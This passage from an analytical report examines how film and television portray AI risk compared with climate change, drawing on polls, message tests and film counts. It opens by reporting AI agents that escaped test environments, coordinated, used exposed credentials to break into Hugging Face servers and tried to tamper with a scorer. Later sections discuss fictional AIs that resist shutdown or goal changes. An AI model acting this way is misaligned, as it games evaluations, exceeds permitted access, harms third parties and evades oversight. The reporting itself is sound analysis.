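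This led some of the agents to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for the site exposed on the internet, and other agents used them to get in. Over the next few days the agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

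One agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others called the hacking unethical and refused to take part. None of the effort raised the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and on 20 July its staff realised its agents were responsible. The company could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet.

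### What the attack does and does not show

The attack shows that capable agents can pursue goals their developers did not intend, work together to do so and damage a real company's security. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

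Once people understood what was going on, they stopped the agents, so this was not a full loss of control. There is also no evidence that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). It was exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously.

The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI says that when it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Both claims come from a company explaining its own failure, and METR and Redwood did not check them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*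 (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7–13 July.

People who fear catastrophe can point out that hundreds of agents kept going for days over a test score, and ask what more capable agents would do for a larger goal. Sceptics can answer that better sandboxes and monitoring would have prevented the attack. The two sides disagree about whether such protections will keep working as AI improves, and one attack by today's systems can't settle the question. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that loss-of-control incidents were now possible.

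The attack is harder for screenwriters to use in everyday stories than a flood, because it was less visible. Anyone can see a flood, and scientists are needed only to connect it to warming. Investigators of the attack had to read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity just to establish what had happened. A thriller about security engineers could make good use of this material, but a character in a romantic comedy can't mention the attack in passing and expect everyone to follow, as she could with a heatwave.

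### Do nearer harms move people more?

Psychological distance is how remote something seems from a person's own life. Something can seem remote because it is far away or far in the future, affects other kinds of people, or is unlikely. Campaigners often assume that people will care more about a danger if it feels closer. By that reasoning, AI advocates should prefer stories about lost jobs to stories about extinction.

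The climate evidence supports the assumption only weakly. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one that reduced psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change the most, but only by 2.3%. None made people put more effort into a task that paid for tree planting. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) adds that most people already see climate change as happening here and now, and that making it feel closer doesn't reliably lead them to act.

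*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for leading with everyday harms of AI. It argues that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The Seismic Foundation employs two of the paper's four authors.

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 people in the United States tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, and children also did well. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and came last or second to last in most groups, although it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

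The test shows which messages people prefer, but not whether psychological distance explains the preference. Losing a job is closer than extinction, but it is also more likely and easier to imagine. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations in the case of AI. Three short messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about existential risk, and none was a story. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and not as a reason for political action.

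*The Day After* complicates their argument because it dealt with nuclear war, which could also end civilisation, and they accept that the film influenced the public. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and millions of viewers remembered the Second World War. AI had no comparable precedent when they wrote. The Hugging Face attack is now a partial precedent, though nobody died and few people remember it as a generation remembered the war.

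### Did the attack change people's minds?

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that a real incident can make the harms of AI visible if someone explains it. In late July, the research firm played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The messages cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In a second round in August, the firm replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe stopped seeming like scaremongering.

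This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use real incidents in fiction, but Engagious gives no figures and does not name a client. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by adding an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction, so the improvement may not be due to the attack alone.

National polls show less movement. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That poll had 1,277 respondents, so the three-point rise could be chance. Neither question was about loss of control.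 The resignations and warnings at AI companies in September would also make it hard to isolate the effect of the attack.

The polls show that many people worry about catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The October poll reported by the Los Angeles Times found that about eight in ten Americans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. This is consistent with the message test, since someone can call both highly important and still pick jobs when forced to choose.

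However, Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking. Viewers may therefore accept a story about a criminal with a powerful AI more readily than one about an AI acting on its own.

Concern about extinction may also be becoming partisan, as concern about climate change did. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If the gap keeps growing, network executives could become as nervous about AI storylines as they once were about climate ones. Protecting workers and keeping AI under human control still have broad support in both parties.

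### Does one danger crowd out the other?

Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign that starts with everyday harms could stall at measures such as age limits for chatbots and never reach the larger harm of catastrophe. They hope that rules introduced for familiar harms will also help against catastrophe. Their model is environmentalism, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy became a single political cause, though they do not claim that AI must follow the same path.

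The step from present harms to future catastrophe may be harder to make in a film or series than in a campaign. Suppose an illustrator loses her job to an image generator. Her story is about whether she finds other work, and nothing in it suggests that an AI system might escape human control. Engagious recommends moving from present problems to the Hugging Face attack and then to future catastrophe. A series could follow that order over several episodes, but a passing mention can cover only one of the three.

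Critics of extinction talk worry that it distracts from harm AI is already doing. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence could draw attention away from more pressing issues. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then divert attention from present harms. The paper replies that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk.

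*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the distraction claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. Depending on the experiment, they then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

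In February 2024, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. An experiment in May gave the critics some support, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and a larger experiment in June found no such drop. In all three experiments, participants worried more about immediate harms than about extinction.

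These results are good evidence against a simple form of the distraction claim, but the experiments used a few headlines, which may affect people differently from a two-hour film, and they measured individual opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether extinction talk diverts funding or regulators' attention. The main results also don't show whether a story about lost jobs could leave viewers thinking less about catastrophe, which is the risk in the advice to lead with everyday harms.

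## How much AI is already on screen, and how much of it concerns the risk researchers describe?

AI is already a common subject in film, so advocates could not complain, as climate groups did, that Hollywood ignores their subject. But many AI characters are helpful robots or conventional villains in machine form. The dangers that worry researchers, such as a system that pursues the wrong goal or companies that build AI too fast, seem to be rarer. Nobody knows exactly how rare, because it is easier to count AI characters than to record their motives.

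### How many films have AI in them?

The largest count is in Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, which covers more than 24,000 films. The newsletter trained a model to classify each film, based on its Wikipedia plot summary, by whether it had an AI character and whether that character was a friend or an enemy of humanity. Nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade have an AI character. The share rose in the 1980s and again from the 2010s. About half of the portrayals were villainous, and that proportion has barely changed in seventy years.

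These figures are rough. They count any robot as AI, so a comic droid is in the same total as a computer that tries to start a nuclear war. Stat Significant gives no error rate for its model and doesn't define "mainstream". Sorting characters into friends and enemies also works badly for a film like *Terminator 2*, in which one machine protects a boy from another.

*Who makes AI?*, a University of Cambridge study of how films portray AI scientists, narrowed more than 1,400 films down to the 142 most influential ones featuring AI between 1920 and 2020. Of the 116 AI scientists in those films, 9 were women. The study did not examine danger, but it found that only 86 of the 142 films showed an AI scientist. The other 56 (39%) show no one whose job was to build the machine, which makes it harder to show that the machine is doing something its makers did not intend.

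Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used software to look for patterns in the stories of 113 films about robots and AI. They found the films by searching the Internet Movie Database and collected 565 pages of synopses. The software grouped passages that used similar words, and the researchers named the groups. The largest, which they called "antagonist", has 27% of the classified text and many words like "gun", "shoot" and "truck". The second largest, "support", has 22% and features "rebel", "ship" and "falcon".

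The percentages are shares of text, so the 27% figure doesn't mean that 27% of AI films have a hostile AI. A franchise with many long synopses affects the result more than a single short film does. The "antagonist" text comes mainly from the *Terminator* films and the "support" text from *Star Wars*, where "falcon" is the name of a spaceship. The method picks out gunfights and chases well, but it can't detect why a machine turned on people.

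Both academic lists are far shorter than Stat Significant's. Even if only 5% of its films had an AI character, that would be 1,200 films, most of which film scholars have never examined. Findings about *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix* may not apply to the rest.

### What about television?

Most of the scripts an entertainment advocacy consultant could influence are episodes of television series. The Norman Lear Center at the University of Southern California, which did the climate count, has transcripts of more than 132,000 television episodes and 35,000 films. Searching them for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "chatbot" would give advocates a figure to compare directly with the one for climate.

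The centre has already done a similar study of medicine. In *The Future is Now*, Korobkova, Giaccardi Vargas and colleagues (2026) searched 53,508 scripts from 2016 to 2022 for 41 terms connected with the future of medicine and found at least one in 2.45% of them. The most common terms were "clinical trial", "stem cell" and "new drug", so the figure is a poor measure of AI on screen, although it includes a mention of a "neural network" in *The Big Bang Theory*.

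Their interviews with ten television writers and producers, most of whom worked on medical dramas, are more useful here. The interviewees saw most current and future AI storylines as negative, partly because a contest between a heroic doctor and an evil AI fits easily into the shows they already make. Ten people are too few to represent all of television. But if they are right, evil AI storylines have spread beyond science fiction into the sort of programme where climate advocates hope to place a passing remark about the weather.

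### Why 15% and 2.8% are not comparable

AI characters appear in 15% of films and climate terms in 2.8% of scripts, but these figures don't show that AI is more than five times as common on screen, because they measure different things. Giaccardi and colleagues searched complete scripts, so one line about sea levels was enough for a script to count. Stat Significant used a model to look for AI characters important enough to appear in a plot summary, so a film that only mentions a chatbot in passing would probably not count.

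This difference makes AI look rarer than it would in a keyword search, but other differences make it look more common. The climate count included television episodes, and a typical episode of a sitcom or police series is less likely to feature a robot than a science-fiction blockbuster is. The AI count also includes every robot, whereas the climate count did not include every storm.

The gap is smaller when only films are compared. Schneider-Mayerson's team noticed climate change in 13% of popular films, close to the 15% for AI, although a brief acknowledgement of climate change is much less than an AI character. The safest conclusion is that AI often has a speaking part, while climate change, when it appears at all, usually gets a line or two.

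### An example with 1,000 films

The starting share could matter to advocates. Suppose that 28 of 1,000 films mention climate change and 150 show AI, setting aside that these figures come from different kinds of count. If climate advocates get a mention into 28 more films, they double the total to 56, whereas 28 more films showing AI would raise that total by only about a fifth, to 178.

If AI advocates got an accurate portrayal of AI into 28 films that would otherwise have had no AI, the number of films with AI would rise from 150 to 178. The original 150 films, 84% of the new total, would be unchanged, so if none of them was accurate, only 16% of films with AI would be. Adding climate change to 28 films would double the number that include it.

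The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 15 of the original films were already accurate, the final share of accurate films is 24%. If advocates improve 28 AI films already in development instead of adding new ones, it is 19%. If they decide that friendly robots don't harm their cause, they might count only films with villainous AI. Those would be half of the original 150, and adding 28 accurate portrayals would bring the share to 27%.

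The example counts all films equally, though one hit can reach more people than dozens of failures. It also leaves out older films, and people who watch a new film about AI may have seen *The Terminator* several times, so the new film competes with forty years of earlier ones as well as with that year's releases. The two sets of 28 would take different amounts of work, because a climate mention can be a single line, while an accurate portrayal of AI may mean changing the plot. Finally, the share of films doesn't measure persuasion, and doubling the number of climate mentions would still leave 944 films without one.

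The most important assumption is that every film with AI in it belongs in the total. If advocates care about misalignment and only 10 of the 150 films concern it, 28 more would nearly quadruple that number. AI would still be common on screen, but AI risk would be as neglected as climate change, so adding mentions could make sense again.

### Which lessons are missing?

Christopher Noessel has made the most direct attempt to compare AI on screen with the concerns of people who study it. In 2017, while working as a designer at IBM, he ran a workshop on the subject at a retreat in Norway. *What AI Stories Aren’t We Telling (That We Should Be)?* describes how he listed the examples his group had remembered and added others from Wikipedia and the Internet Movie Database. The final list had about 115 entries, from *Metropolis* (1927) to *Blade Runner 2049*.

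For each entry, he asked what a viewer might conclude people should do about AI now. *Untold AI* (2018) lists the 35 resulting lessons. He also gathered recommendations from manifestos on AI by researchers and other groups, merged those that overlapped, and matched them to the lessons. He counted any recommendation without a matching lesson as a story that screen science fiction had not told.

Noessel's *Untold AI* (2018) lists 27 subjects related to AI that were missing from science fiction and 22 that appeared in it. The missing ones included making an AI explain its reasoning, letting people appeal to a human against its decisions, and keeping it out of the hands of criminals. Science fiction had also neglected methods for evaluating risk, ways to measure whether AI was becoming dangerous, and the need to manage labour markets that AI disrupts. Lost jobs did best in Trippenbach and colleagues'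 message test, so advocates who want to talk about present harms may have found a subject that was absent from science fiction, at least in 2018.

Noessel counted "AGI's goals must be aligned with ours" among the recommendations that did appear on screen (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person). He also found stories about keeping AI controllable and about preventing any one group from monopolising it. By that measure, films appear to have covered misalignment, the main subject of AI safety, for decades.

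But Noessel matched lessons to recommendations loosely. He counted the lesson that AI will try to subjugate people as one about aligned goals, so any film with a robot tyrant qualifies. He saw the weakness, and complained that when an AI is the villain it is "often wrong for no reason or a silly reason", such as being evil by nature or wanting revenge. A viewer could watch dozens of these films without learning that a machine can be dangerous while doing what someone asked it to do.

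The lessons closer to misalignment were much less common. Noessel's *Untold AI video*, a page that collects many of the later posts, also gives the average critics' score on Rotten Tomatoes for the titles behind each lesson:

| Lesson | Rank by frequency, out of 35 | Average critics' score |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be a useful servant | 1 | 71% |
| Evil people will use AI | 2 | 60% |
| AI will try to subjugate people | 3 | 68% |
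| AI will develop feelings or sentience by itself | 10 | 42% |
| People will not matter to AI or its goals | 15 | 76% |
| People will rely on AI too much and lose skills | 19 | 95% |
| AI will pursue its goal by unreasonable means | 23 | 60% |
| AI will resist changes to a harmful goal | 25 | 53% |
| AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways | 26 | 52% |

The ranks come from the judgement of one person, Noessel, who called the tagging "wholly debateable" and more of a craft than a science. He gave a long-running series such as *Star Trek: The Next Generation* the same weight as a single film. Some of his matches are also hard to reconcile. He found the lesson that several AIs may keep each other in check on screen, yet he lists building AIs that balance each other among the recommendations that never appeared. In a later poster, the number of missing recommendations rose from 27 to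 29 after he added more manifestos, including one he had helped to write.

### Are the researchers' concerns as rare as climate change?

Noessel's figures allow a rough estimate for misalignment. He names 12 titles with the tenth most common lesson, that AI spontaneously becomes sentient or emotional. The three lessons at the bottom of the table rank lower, so each should appear in no more than 12 of his 115 or so titles, or about one in ten. If the same were true of the 15% of films that have AI characters, each lesson would appear in no more than about 1.5% of all films, which is about half the share of scripts with a climate term.

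This estimate is an upper limit for each lesson, not a measurement, and it assumes that findings about a list of mostly famous titles apply to films in general. Together, the three lessons could appear in more films than any one of them does. The estimate also leaves out stories in which people don't matter to an AI. That theme describes some kinds of misalignment well, and it ranks higher, at 15th. Misalignment is therefore fairly common in films about AI if it is defined broadly, and rare only if a story has to give some idea of how the AI came to have the wrong goal.

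Some well-known titles do meet the stricter test. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of the crew to protect the mission. In "Autofac", an episode of the anthology series *Electric Dreams*, an automated company keeps selling goods to the survivors of an apocalypse because its purpose is to maximise sales. *Person of Interest*, a prime-time crime drama that ran from 2011 to 2016, scored highest in Noessel's ranking of how well titles matched the manifestos. Without help from an organised campaign, it dealt with AI that resists changes to its goals, AI that carries out an instruction in a way nobody wanted, and the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same things, such as power.

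Competitive haste is harder to find on screen. Researchers worry that companies or countries will cut corners on safety because each fears that another will get there first. None of the 35 lessons describes this. The closest, ranked ninth, is that AI will develop too quickly for people to manage, which concerns the speed of the technology rather than the haste of its makers. Noessel lists the need for researchers to cooperate among the missing recommendations. Corporate greed did appear. In *Alien*, a company lets its crew die so that it can obtain a dangerous creature, and uses AI to carry out the plan. Greedy companies are familiar villains, but films and shows less often depict decent people taking a risk they all dislike because they expect a rival to take it anyway.

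Gradual loss of control means that people hand more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. Films tend to show a sudden takeover instead, though some come close to showing gradual loss of control. The lesson that people will depend on AI and lose their own skills ranked 19th. The titles that teach it had an average critics' score of 95%, among the highest of any lesson, which suggests that critics don't dislike the subject. But there may be very few such titles, and Noessel gave each episode of *Black Mirror* the high score of the whole series.

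Peiro and colleagues also found stories in which the threat is a system rather than an individual robot. About 12% of the text they classified dealt with systems that dictate how people live, but most of that text came from the *Matrix* films. These films are set after the machines have won, and they give the audience little idea of how a society might give up control through a series of decisions that seem sensible.

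A keyword search can't count these themes reliably, because characters rarely say "misalignment". People would have to watch the films, as Schneider-Mayerson's team did for climate change, and record whether the AI acts against its developers' wishes, whether the plot includes a reason for this, and whether people can still stop it. Until that is done, it is plausible that competitive haste and gradual loss of control are as rare on screen as climate change, but doubtful that misalignment in general is.

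Writers may have avoided some of these subjects because they are difficult to film. Noessel points out that building technology is slow and repetitive, so films usually reduce it to a montage. A story about monitoring an AI has to explain both the AI and the monitor before anything can happen. He thinks police and courtroom dramas could tell such a story, since they already make investigations exciting. Climate advocates could ask for a solar panel in the background of a shot, but there is no equally easy way to show a safety test that a company skipped.

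### Recent releases

Noessel compiled his list in 2018, before chatbots made AI part of everyday life. Films and series from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of whether writers have since begun to write more about the risks that concern researchers.

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) comes closest to depicting an AI catastrophe. Its villain, the Entity, is an all-knowing program that tries to start a nuclear war. Stat Significant complained that the characters spend many scenes discussing the Entity's plan and that the Entity has little beyond that plan. *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) includes a military robot that stops obeying orders. *Tron: Ares* (2025) shows some of the haste that competition causes, as two technology companies race to bring digital creations into the physical world and one loses control of its artificial soldier. All three films are closer to AI risk than a comic droid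 is, but they still turn the danger into an enemy that the hero can chase or fight.

*Mercy*, released in January 2026, puts a man on trial before an AI judge. The film enters new territory, since Noessel had named the right to appeal to a person against an AI's decision as one of the missing subjects and had specifically mentioned court cases. The HBO comedy *The Comeback*, which returned in 2026 after twelve years, tells a story about AI in the entertainment business rather than a robot uprising. Its co-creator, Michael Patrick King, said that the rise of AI was the reason to bring it back, according to mikehughes.tv's *AI in TV*.

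These five prominent titles suggest that AI on screen has become more varied since 2018 and that rogue machines are still popular with studios, but they can't establish how common any theme is. None of the five is mainly about people slowly giving up control.

The market for films about AI may also be saturated. Slashdot's *Hollywood's AI Bet Isn't Paying Off*, which summarises an article in WIRED, lists *The Final Reckoning*, *M3GAN 2.0*, *Tron: Ares* and *Mercy* as commercial disappointments. According to Fortune's *Lord of the Rings cracks top 10 in wintry box office weekend* (2026), *Mercy* cost $60 million and took $11.2 million in North America in its first weekend, topping the box office only because a winter storm kept many people at home and there was little competition. Only 20% of its reviews were positive. Audiences may have rejected these films because they were bad rather than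 because they were about AI. But an executive who has seen the figures may hesitate over any script with an AI in it, including one about a danger that films have neglected.

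## What would a more accurate portrayal be, and who decides?

Critics of how films portray AI usually object to five conventions: the machine becomes conscious, it hates people, it has a human body, it is a single villain, and a hero defeats it. Safety researchers broadly agree that an AI system could be dangerous without consciousness, hatred or a body. They disagree about whether the danger would come from one system and whether people could defeat it. The groups that complain about AI films also want different portrayals instead, so a writer who asked for an accurate one could get several answers.

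### Consciousness and hatred

Films have long linked the danger of AI to consciousness. RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue*, by the film scholar Paula Murphy, gives the example of *The Invisible Boy* (1957), in which a supercomputer becomes sentient and revolts. Most safety researchers think consciousness is irrelevant to the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* compares AI to a heat-seeking missile, which has a goal in the sense that it pursues a target, whether or not it feels anything.

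Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, take a similar view. In the book's online supplement *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, they define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. They guess that a machine could have this ability without inner experience, much as a robot arm works without blood. They think today's systems are probably not conscious, though they say they are less sure every year.

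A film in which the danger begins when the machine wakes up implies that machines are safe until then. But "self-aware" can also mean something more modest, that a machine is good at modelling itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any superhuman AI to be very good at this. In *Terminator 2*, the military system Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. Skynet needs only this modest kind of self-awareness to work out what its operators are about to do. Few viewers will distinguish it from waking up unless a character points out the difference.

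Researchers also reject the idea that a dangerous AI would hate people. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. The Future of Life Institute compares this to someone building a hydroelectric dam, who has nothing against ants but will still flood an anthill that is in the way.

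In 2022, the pseudonymous writer skluug argued that critics had misremembered *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper had complained about films in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In the film, Skynet attacks because it sees all people as a threat, and HAL in *2001* turns on the crew when they discuss disconnecting it, which would endanger the mission. Both motives fit what researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Skluug concedes that AIs in other films do show contempt for humanity. In *The Matrix*, an AI agent compares humanity to a disease.

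This is a good defence of Skynet's motive, but Soares describes a slightly different one. His AI might barely notice people. Skynet sees them as a threat and so has a reason to hunt them down, which suits a thriller much better. Viewers may also forget the motive. Matthew Yglesias defends the comparison in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, but he accepts that fights take up most of the films' screen time and that many people remember little else.

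### Bodies, lone villains and heroes

A dangerous AI would not need a body. The Future of Life Institute says an internet connection would be enough, since a superhuman AI could manipulate financial markets or pay people to do things for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies either. The Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of sciences, has pointed out that much useful AI is also invisible, such as the systems that help doctors detect breast cancer.

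Giving AI a body gives film-makers something to film. Farsight, a magazine about the future, notes that a metal box with flashing buttons would have made a dull Skynet. The convention also has a little scientific support, since some researchers suspect that AI can't reach human-level intelligence without a body. And the best-known films rely on robot bodies less than their posters suggest. HAL is a voice and a camera lens, while Skynet is a computer network that builds robots to kill people.

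Experts disagree more about whether a single villain is accurate. Skluug calls *The Terminator* a fairly accurate picture of one scenario that some researchers fear, in which a single system quickly becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone. Paul Christiano has described another, in which society comes to depend on many AI systems that seek influence, including military power, and then breaks down when they fail. Murphy suggests that people's everyday entanglement with AI could be a greater threat than one rogue machine, because nobody can capture or destroy that entanglement.

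The Hugging Face attack had no single villain. In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, broadcast in September 2026, the science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel called the agents' messages "zany". They reminded him of *Ex Machina*, in which a robot charms a young programmer into helping her escape and then leaves him to die. Viewers realise only at the end that they never knew what she was thinking. The film has a single robot with a human body, yet Brumfiel thought it captured how hard it is to predict what an AI system will do.

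Critics of films in which a human hero defeats the AI disagree about whether a real one would be harder or easier to stop. Skluug says films make the contest roughly fair because there would be no story if people had no chance, and concludes that the real danger might be "worse than Terminator". IBM's *Modern solutions could save the day in many AI disaster films* argues that existing guardrails could stop many of these rebellions almost before they began. IBM sells AI, and the Hugging Face attack makes its confidence look premature. But people did stop the agents in that attack, so it doesn't show that resistance is hopeless.

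*Terminator 2* is also more complex than a fight between a hero and a machine. Its heroes try to prevent Skynet from existing, and they persuade the scientist whose work would lead to it to help them destroy his research. Roberts (2026), in *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History*, calls the film's message more relevant than ever. Despite its time-travelling, liquid-metal robot, the plot is very helpful to people who want companies to stop before they build something dangerous.

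### What the critics want instead

The Future of Life Institute has two complaints about AI on screen, and they lead to different kinds of story. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, makes the first in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, where she says that every early article about its work on AI risk came with a picture of the Terminator. The institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* makes the second, that fiction offers too few futures worth wanting, and cites *Star Trek* as a model.

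The institute has already tried to get such stories written. It gave $170,000 to Hollywood, Health & Society, which also advises writers on climate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Southern California*. The grant covered both irresponsible uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, and positive visions. The two organisations also ran a television scriptwriting contest with the Writers Guild of America East. Hollywood, Health & Society asked for stories set between 2045 and 2100 in a future people would want to live in. One winner imagined a town where AI serves everyone equally, until a rare murder unsettles it.

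The Future of Life Institute wants frightening stories as well as hopeful ones. Its *Superintelligence Imagined* contest asked for creative work about the dangers of AI far beyond human ability. The institute's standard of accuracy is fairly loose. In an earlier competition, imagined worlds had to be plausible and internally consistent but did not have to be the most likely outcome, so a film of either kind could meet the standard.

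The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) called for a wider range of stories and more honesty about uncertainty. It drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts, held jointly with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. It warned that exaggerated hopes could create a bubble that damages public confidence when it bursts, while false fears could lead to excessive regulation or distract people from biased decisions and lost privacy. The Centre describes the aim as balancing AI's potential and its pitfalls.

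The Royal Society's idea of balance is not neutral, though. Its press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), said that more diverse portrayals were needed "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may not want the public to be more confident. The report itself acknowledged that extreme fear can be useful, since some participants thought it had helped make the nuclear industry take safety seriously.

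Critics of the technology industry want less attention on all-powerful machines. Nature reports that many AI researchers and ethicists are frustrated by talk of doomsday. They argue that it encourages countries to race one another, weakens the case for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. These critics could object to the subject of a film about misalignment even if it were scrupulously accurate. They would probably prefer a film about a company and the people its product harms.

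AI companies have a commercial interest in favourable stories, though their leaders have also warned of extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers" for a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blamed "doomers" for the public's negative feelings about AI. Google has its own film programme.

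Optimistic films also get money from outside the AI companies. Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the XPrize competitions, complains in Observer's *XPrize's Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood's Dystopian Narrative* that everything from *Terminator* to *Black Mirror* shows a bleak future. According to TechRadar's *'There is nothing like human'*, his film competition has put $2.5 million towards turning the winning trailer, which its makers generated with AI, into a feature.

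This is awkward for the Future of Life Institute, because a viewer can't tell a hopeful film made to guide AI development from one made to sell AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist, went to a 2024 Stanford workshop for film-makers and AI researchers to plead for more hopeful stories. Another participant told him that writing them made it hard not to feel like a shill for big technology companies, and he says the remark stopped him dead. The film-maker Sophie Barthes replied that audiences need truthful stories more than hopeful ones, as Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Ethics of AI through Narrative* (2025) recounts.

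### Why disagreement makes correction harder

Suppose a studio has a script in which an AI seizes the power grid and an engineer outwits it. Soares would probably say that the AI is too easy to beat. IBM's article suggests that ordinary safeguards would have stopped it early. The critics in Nature might ask why the villain isn't the company that sold the AI. Diamandis would presumably prefer a film in which the grid runs well. Each could call their version more accurate, and the studio would have no obvious way to choose between them.

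Climate consultants can avoid the question of who decides what is accurate, because adding a mention only requires them to offer a fact that the writer is free to use. A consultant who wants to correct a portrayal has to tell the writer that something in the script is wrong, and the writer may reasonably ask who says so. Experts are too divided on AI catastrophe to settle that question. Correcting portrayals may suit a subject that is already common on screen, but a lack of consensus hinders it more than it hinders adding mentions.

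Even the starting point for a more accurate portrayal of AI is disputed. Melanie Mitchell, who studies human and machine intelligence, told National Geographic that whether today's chatbots are a step towards the AI of films is "the big debate". Lists of AI myths also differ. IBM's article treats the public's fixation on science-fiction films as an obstacle to understanding the real risks, while an article from UniSC, an Australian university, calls it a comforting myth that human-level AI is just science fiction.

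Expert advice on AI also goes out of date quickly. In 2018 the Royal Society said that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all. A consultant who repeated this would have steered writers away from near-future stories about it. By late 2026 some people who build AI feared a catastrophe within the decade. They may be wrong, but the 2018 advice no longer represents the range of expert opinion.

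A consultant could borrow a standard of accuracy, as Noessel did when he compared screen stories with published manifestos, but whoever picks the manifestos then decides what counts as accurate. The Royal Society called controlling public narratives "neither achievable nor desirable". In practice, the final decision belongs to writers and studios, who also have to make something people will watch. Thickstun learned this when he and Barthes tried to turn his research on hidden marks in AI-generated text into a scene, and he came away with more sympathy for screenwriters who get technology wrong.

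### Could advocates correct only the shared errors?

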